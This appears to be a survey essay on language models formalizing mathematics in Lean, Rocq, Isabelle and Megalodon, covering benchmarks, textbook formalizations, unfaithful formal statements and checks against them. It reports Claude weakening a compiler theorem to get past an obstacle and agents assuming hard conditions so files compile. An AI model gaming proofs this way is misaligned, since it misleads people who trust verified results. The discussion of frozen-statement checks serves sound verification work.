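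Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, had Claude Fable 5 design a set of Rocq tools for agents. It added one feature at a time and kept those that helped smaller models. On the Rocq version of miniF2F, with five minutes per problem, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50% with only the compiler and 80% with the tools, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 54% to 88%. A lemma search tool did not improve results, although the agents used it heavily.

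Five larger tasks came closer to research formalization. Given a description in words, an agent had to write definitions, functions and lemmas in several files on top of MathComp, and the result had to pass a test suite. With the new tools, Sonnet succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, Terra in 10 of 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With only the compiler, they succeeded in 10, 8 and 3 runs respectively. The runs lasted at most 15 minutes, so they give little evidence of what an agent could do with more time.

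*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that plans a proof first, then looks for lemmas that suit the plan. On a large benchmark of theorems from existing Rocq projects, the agent proved 22.58% more theorems than the previous best system with the same number of model calls.

### One topology textbook in two systems

The clearest evidence from outside Lean and Rocq comes from two attempts to formalize the same textbook, Munkres's *Topology*. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, used Megalodon, a little-known proof checker based on set theory. Its library covers basic set theory and the real numbers but almost no analysis. Urban ran ChatGPT 5.2 in a loop that repeated the same prompt whenever the agent stopped, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks, for about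 $100 in subscription fees.

The longest proof, at 10,369 lines, is for a step of the Tietze extension theorem. The theorem extends a continuous function from a closed subset of a normal space (one in which disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighbourhoods) to the whole space. For a function with values between −1 and 1, the textbook proof sums an infinite series of continuous functions, and the error after n terms is at most (2/3)ⁿ. The proof then finishes by applying the general theorem that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

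The agent's formal treatment of such limits relied on complete metric spaces, which the textbook defines only in section 43, eight sections after the Tietze theorem. Without the general theorem, the agent kept adding terms by hand. Twelve terms still leave an error of up to 0.8%, and no finite number would have been enough. The attempt grew from 865 to 5,408 lines in almost four hours before the agent moved the missing theory earlier in the file. Urban also reports that the agent at first wrote placeholders and special cases instead of general definitions, which could mislead it later.

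Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, including Urban, then repeated the project in Isabelle (*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, 2026). ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions, the statements and many of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rest. After 24 working days they had 85,472 lines with 806 results and no `sorry`, whereas the Megalodon version still had significant gaps.

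Much of the difference came from Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that selects relevant facts from the library, passes a goal to outside automatic provers and rebuilds their proof in Isabelle. The agent wrote an outline with `sorry` at every step, ran Sledgehammer on all the steps at once, then split up those that failed. People adopted this rule after proof commands chosen by the model had repeatedly led to searches lasting minutes. The proof of the Tietze theorem took 324 lines, or 3,597 with the rest of its section. The comparison is imperfect because the Isabelle project used a second model and the Megalodon version includes exercises.

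For topology, the models passed the set X and its family of open sets T to every theorem explicitly instead of using locales or type classes. Their definition of a topology omitted the condition that open sets are subsets of X, so {∅, {0}, {1}, {0, 1}} counts as a topology on the one-point set {0}. Bryant and colleagues found no theorems that this omission made false. The weaker definition makes a theorem more general when it occurs as an assumption, but a theorem that has it as a conclusion proves less than the textbook's.

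Other statements lost content too. The formal Theorem 19.1, on the product topology, omits the condition that all but finitely many factors of a basic open set are whole spaces, which distinguishes this topology from the box topology. The formal Lemma 23.1 only restates the definition of connectedness.

Because it uses explicit sets, the project also cannot directly use the topology in Isabelle's own library, which is based on a type class. Paulson, working with Claude Opus 4.6, proved the Urysohn metrization theorem in 275 lines with the type class. The same theorem takes 1,196 lines in the Munkres project, which had to define regular and metrizable spaces again. To apply the project's theorems to the library's spaces, someone would first have to prove that the two sets of definitions agree.

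Smaller Isabelle projects combine models with the same automation. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, presents a prover that proves some lemmas Sledgehammer cannot, but the models that wrote its code could not reliably implement the planned feature for repairing failed proofs. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a system that verifies consensus protocols and tries Sledgehammer on a failed proof before asking the model again.

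### Why most of the work is in Lean

Pham and colleagues attribute Lean's prominence to Mathlib and to Lean being both a proof assistant and a programming language. They also note, as a drawback, that models must handle type-class lookup and a library that keeps changing. Success has reinforced the choice of Lean, as developers trained AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and their successors on it, and most benchmarks followed.

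Training on Lean also makes comparisons harder. Viennot and colleagues moved their tools from Rocq to Lean and tested Sonnet on 60 Putnam problems. Sonnet solved 33% with their tools, no more than with the compiler alone, and 42% with an established set of Lean tools. They could not rule out that Sonnet had trained with the established tools or had seen published solutions. Baudart and colleagues expect the gap between proof assistants to narrow, because general-purpose models learn most of their mathematics independently of any formal language.

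Isabelle has some advantages over Lean. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) describes a logic project carried out in both. Isabelle's proof search found the proofs, and its model finder, which had no counterpart on the Lean side, produced all the counterexamples to false statements. A model finder can also show that a theorem is not vacuous by producing an example that satisfies its assumptions.

*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) is the broadest direct comparison. It collects the same theorems in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, another long-established proof assistant. Some of the Isabelle versions come from the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's main collection of contributed work. Five models translated files from each system into the others, with one attempt and no feedback. The best, GPT-5.5, produced statements that compiled in 29.1% of cases and complete proofs in 10.5%.

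No system was easiest for every task. Isabelle was among the easiest systems to translate statements into and the hardest for proofs, where success rates were between 1.9% and 3.2%. When the models started from contest problems in English, about a third of their statements compiled in Rocq and HOL Light, 11% in Lean and 9% in Isabelle. On *MATP-BENCH* (2025), an earlier benchmark of problems with diagrams, success rates were likewise higher in Rocq than in Lean or Isabelle.

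Whether a file depended on a library affected proof translation more than the underlying logic did. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the proofs in files that contain their own definitions and axioms, but only 5.2% in files that depend on a library. Lean and Rocq have closely related logics, yet translation between them was not consistently easier.

None of these experiments tests condition checking, and no published experiment seems to give one model the same abstract theorem and the same concrete case in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Such a test would be hard to make fair, because people divide the same mathematics differently in each system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, first in Rocq and then in Lean. The Lean version splits one piece of algebra into 72 lemmas, and the Rocq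 version splits it into 49. The agent proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, partly because each one was simpler.

Length is no better as a measure. The Lean proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem by Nie and colleagues is about fifteen times as long as the handwritten Rocq proof, but the Rocq count leaves out MathComp, which contains a lot of group theory developed for that proof.

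## When the formal statement does not say what the paper says

A proof assistant checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the paper. Experts judged 95.7% of Paper2Lean's statements faithful. One of the unfaithful ones, a remark about the Kadec–Klee property, assumed its own conclusion. In a Rocq compiler proof, Claude got past an obstacle by weakening a theorem until it implied nothing about programs that run forever.

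Such mismatches are easy to introduce when applying a general theorem. The general theorem already has a proof, so the remaining work is to write definitions and prove conditions. If a condition is hard to prove, an agent can make the file compile by assuming it. A slightly wrong new definition breaks nothing, because no older theorem depends on it. Small changes to the Lasso example produce such faults, and Lean accepts them all.

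### A condition assumed instead of proved

In the worked example, the Lipschitz bound on the gradient was a lemma with a proof. Here the bound is part of the definition of the problem:

```lean
class Lasso (A : Matrix (Fin m) (Fin n) ℝ) (b : Fin m → ℝ) (μ : ℝ) where
  μ_pos : 0 < μ
  L : NNReal
  L_pos : (0 : ℝ) < L
  f_lip : LipschitzWith L (gradient fun x : V n ↦ 1 / 2 * ‖A *ᵥ x - b‖₂ ^ 2)
```

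The final convergence theorem can now cite `p.f_lip`, and the file compiles without `sorry`. The theorem's text is unchanged, because the new assumption is inside the type of `p`. The theorem is true, and it isn't vacuous, since a suitable L exists for every matrix. But anyone with a particular matrix must prove the Lipschitz bound before using the theorem, and that bound was a large part of what connected the general theorem to the Lasso.

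Assuming the bound instead of proving it can also hide a mistake. The correct constant is the norm of AᵀA, which is the square of the norm of A. Suppose the author forgets the square and writes the norm of A into `f_lip`. If the bound were a lemma, the author would notice the mistake because the lemma could not be proved. As a field, it compiles, but the class now covers only matrices whose norm is at most 1.

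The matrix A = diag(1, 2) has norm 2, so the theorem appears to allow a step size of 1/2. With b = (3, 2) and μ = 1, starting from zero, the second entry of the iterate alternates between 0 and 1.5 forever. The objective stays at least 1.125 above its minimum, while the supposed bound drops to 0.91 after five steps. The Lean theorem is still true, because nobody can construct a `Lasso` for this matrix, but a reader who trusts the name of the class would choose a step size that doesn't work.

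### Assumptions that contradict each other

The original class also had the field `A_ne`, which requires that A is not zero. An author who wants a more general theorem might delete it, and the final theorem would still have a proof. For nonzero A, the old argument works. For A = 0, the constant L is 0, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The step size must then be positive and also at most 0, and from a contradiction one can prove anything:

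```lean
theorem anything (t L : ℝ) (hL : L = 0) (t_pos : 0 < t) (t_le : t ≤ 1 / L) :
    (1 : ℝ) = 2 := by
  rw [hL, div_zero] at t_le
  linarith
```

The new theorem seems to cover every matrix, but it is vacuous for A = 0 because Lean's convention allows no step size in that case. On paper, every step size works for this matrix.

Losing one useless matrix does little harm, but the same contradiction can affect nearly every case if L is a natural number and Lean rounds 1/L down to 0 before converting the result.

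### A definition that quietly differs

Many convergence theorems promise only a stationary point. For a smooth function, this is a point where the gradient is zero, and someone might carry that definition over to the Lasso:

```lean
def IsStationary (F : V n → ℝ) (x : V n) : Prop := gradient F x = 0

example (F : V n → ℝ) (h : ¬ DifferentiableAt ℝ F 0) : IsStationary F 0 :=
  gradient_eq_zero_of_not_differentiableAt h
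```

The Lasso objective has no gradient where an entry of x is zero, and Mathlib sets the gradient to zero wherever it doesn't exist. If a stationary point is defined as a point where the gradient is zero, then x = 0 is a stationary point of every Lasso problem. A program that always returns zero would satisfy a theorem that a method converges to a stationary point. In the numerical example, the objective at zero is 6.5, while its minimum is 3.375.

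Obvious tests don't expose the error. Every true minimizer satisfies the definition, and the point (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, 1), correctly fails it. To expose the error, a test needs a point at a corner that is not a minimizer. The usual fix is to use generalized gradients. At zero in this example, these are all the (p, q) with p between −4 and −2 and q between −5 and −3. The zero vector is not among them, so zero is not stationary.

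### Missing and buried statements

Sometimes the formal code does not contain the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers.

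In other cases the statement is present but hard to read. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

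He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one missing and make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that the Lasso theorem about stationary points is stated correctly, because a wrong definition only makes that theorem easier to prove.

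Meta's ATLAS project shows how widespread such errors can be. Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction on the Lean community's forum. Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved only the results already in Mathlib. These comments cover only two books, but Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check the meaning of the statements, and those models missed errors that human readers soon found.

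### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is hard in principle as well as in practice. They also warn that when a model only has to find a Lean proof of an already translated theorem, its success is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

For example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but that product is −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Gui and colleagues had found that smaller models also usually restored the standard proof when someone had altered the text.

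Bastounis and colleagues' theorem concerns the harder task of translating a whole text without changing its meaning. For example, a textbook might list polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients and variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For one index e, it defines N as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. They prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether N exists.

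The proof uses the theorem behind the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. The theorem gives, for every program e, a polynomial pₑ such that pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even if it can look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem.

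As a condition alternates more times between "for all" and "there exists", it becomes harder still to decide whether the object it defines exists, and this difficulty has no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem whose answer an algorithm can reach through a fixed finite number of nested limits.

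They also explain why a system can't just propose translations until Lean accepts one. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the root x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. The fault is the same as with 1/0 in the Lasso.

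### Does the theorem limit ordinary papers?

The theorem assumes a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. Such a translator may not reply that it cannot tell, and it may not ask the author. It also may not turn the existence of N into an explicit assumption, although this is easy to do in Lean:

```lean
example (B : ℕ → Prop) (N : ℕ) (hN : IsLeast {n | B n} N)
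    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (N + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Here `B n` stands for "the equation has no solution for this n", and `hN` is the assumption that N is the smallest such number. By the criterion of Bastounis and colleagues, a translator should refuse when N does not exist, but this version compiles in either case. It claims less than the textbook, whose author took N's existence for granted, but it makes that assumption explicit in `hN`.

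The theorem is also about the worst case over all polynomials, so it gives no estimate of how often such a question comes up in an ordinary paper. The halting problem is undecidable, yet people regularly prove that particular programs halt. An author who defines the smallest number with some property normally proves that such a number exists, and a translator only has to follow that proof. If the proof is missing, the paper has a gap that a human reader could not always fill either.

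Published responses mostly accept the theorem and look for what remains possible. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) distinguishes listing the possible readings of a sentence, which a program can always do, from choosing the faithful one, which no program can do in general. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) avoids the choice by generating many candidate formulas and looking for the weakest one that implies the sentence and the strongest one that follows from it. Suppose a paper claims a convergence rate "for step sizes up to 1/L" without making clear whether 1/L is included. A theorem for step sizes t ≤ 1/L implies the one for t < 1/L, so proving the first covers both readings. Someone who wants to use the claim as an assumption can safely assume only the second. The method still needs a judge to compare formulas with the English sentence, and no formal proof can replace that judge.

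Current models often fail to notice missing information. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports a test in which eight models judged translations without seeing the surrounding definitions and assumptions. For 85 items, the remaining text was not enough to determine whether the translation was faithful. The best model recognized this for only 28.2% of them, and models often gave a definite verdict anyway. No theorem about computability explains this failure, since a model only had to notice that something was missing.

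### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with Lean code, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. According to the description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the two final theorems hold for every positive viscosity. One shows that for some smooth initial data and smooth external force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The other is a similar result for periodic flows. They correspond to two of the alternatives in the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem.

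Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written proof, so it cannot show that the written arguments are correct. They do not dispute these theorems or claim that the written proof is wrong.

Their first example is a lemma about reversing a derivative. Let N now be the operator that differentiates a function on a two-dimensional torus in the fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). In a Fourier series, reversing N means dividing the coefficient at frequency k by a multiple of v·k, which can be as small as a constant divided by |k|. The paper bounds m derivatives of N⁻¹F by m + 4 derivatives of F:

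‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where ‖·‖ₘ is the largest size of any derivative up to order m. With m + 4 derivatives under control, the coefficients of F shrink like |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives and dividing by v·k uses up m + 1 of these powers. The remaining |k|⁻³ has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof sums a series with |k|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs m + 5 derivatives of F and proves a weaker bound.

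The second example comes from the proof that two solutions with the same data are equal. To bound an integral involving the pressure, the paper cites a theorem that operators called Riesz transforms are bounded on the function space L^(3/2). The Lean proof instead uses a Sobolev inequality to pass to L², where the boundedness follows easily from Fourier analysis, so it does not depend on the cited theorem. But the inequality introduces a derivative, so the resulting bound contains a gradient term that the paper's bound lacks, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

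Both differences matter only for some purposes. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, so a reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down does not need the paper's lemmas. But a reader cannot cite the Lean proof for the lemma with four derivatives, though the short Fourier argument above is easy to check by hand. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorems but not for every lemma.

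Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their suspicions about both passages, and it produced a description of each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They call the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming. They also expect mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but have not examined it in the same detail.

A separate dispute is whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole in the problem's wording, which allows an external force. Comparing the Lean statement with the paper cannot settle this, because both include the force.

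### Checks and what each one catches

The first check is to read the final statement. Liehr and colleagues point out that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They trained people in their community with a game in which a language model translates a theorem twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and players look for the error. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his own papers were formalized correctly.

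Someone who read only the theorem would probably miss all three Lasso faults, because they depend on definitions. The reader has to trace every name in the statement back to Mathlib and know Mathlib's default values. That means reading a few dozen lines for the Lasso and thousands for the Hodge conjecture.

Another check is to prove that some object satisfies all the assumptions. In Lean, this means constructing an instance of the class and a step size that meets the bound. This is impossible for A = 0, which exposes the contradiction. The choice of object matters because, with the wrong Lipschitz constant, the identity matrix passes (its norm is 1) but diag(1, 2) fails. Proving that every nonzero matrix gives an instance would amount to proving the missing lemma. This check does not help with a definition like `IsStationary`, which is too easy to satisfy. Catching that error requires a proof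 that some object that should fail the definition does fail it.

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes gaps in the proof. A typical complete proof depends on three standard axioms of Lean: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal in a quotient. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalization of an older existence theorem for Navier–Stokes, gives this list and states that the project does not claim smoothness or uniqueness. The Lasso faults would not appear in such a list, because Lean does not count a theorem's hypotheses or a class's fields as axioms.

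To stop an agent from changing the theorem, one can compare its result with a frozen statement. Lean's Comparator does this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the guarantee depends on the kernel being correct and on the submitted code not escaping its sandbox. A similar tool with a frozen statement would have caught the weakened compiler theorem. The check does not help if the frozen statement itself is wrong. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends statement files that import only Mathlib, since they give everyone a clear target. The statement then rests only on definitions that many people have read and used.

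A second, independent formalization can test whether the formal statement matches the paper's. If two people define the same notion and the definitions can be proved equivalent in Lean, a mistake by one of them is unlikely. For the Lasso, someone who defined stationary points with generalized gradients would find that the two definitions disagree at zero. This test is weaker when one language model writes both versions, because it may make the same mistake twice. The test also doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence in the paper was meant to say.

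*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system in which one agent splits a paper into statements and a reviewer agent checks whether each one is correct and has a single sensible reading. If the context settles a statement's meaning, the system records that reading as a clarification that the author can edit. Otherwise it stops and asks the author in ordinary mathematical language. It also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantively change a main result. It links every hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption in the paper that it formalizes and marks the assumptions that the paper leaves implicit. An author reading a list of these links would have a good chance of spotting the Lipschitz bound in the `Lasso` class.

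The system's developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about the effects of treatments under extreme conditions, it spelled out 94 readings of the text and found that five of the seven results were false as printed. One of the false results gives a formula for the effect of a treatment when a random influence W is very large. Its proof replaced an average over all subjects with an average over treated subjects. That step is valid if treatment is independent of the outcomes once W is known, but the paper assumed only that they are independent when W is ignored.

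The reviewer agent found a counterexample. Treatment is assigned by a coin toss. Treated subjects have outcome W, and the others would have had outcome T(W) if treated, where T turns large values into values near 1 and small values into large ones. T is chosen so that T(W) and W have the same distribution, so the paper's assumption holds. But when W is very large, only the treated half has a large outcome. The formula uses only that half and gives 3/2, but the true value is 3/4. The authors accepted a repair that adds the missing independence condition.

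All seven revised results then had Lean proofs without `sorry` or extra axioms. One proof relies on a convergence rate from another paper, which the Lean code takes as an explicit assumption. As with the altered `Lasso` class, the theorem assumes something that nobody has proved in Lean, but here the final report lists the assumption. Of the other two papers, one had twelve results, all proved in Lean as printed. In the other, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two for which it found no repair that kept the claim.

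The system depends on an author who is available and reads the proposals carefully. It can also run without questions and let the author review its decisions afterwards, but its developers recommend this only for a first pass.
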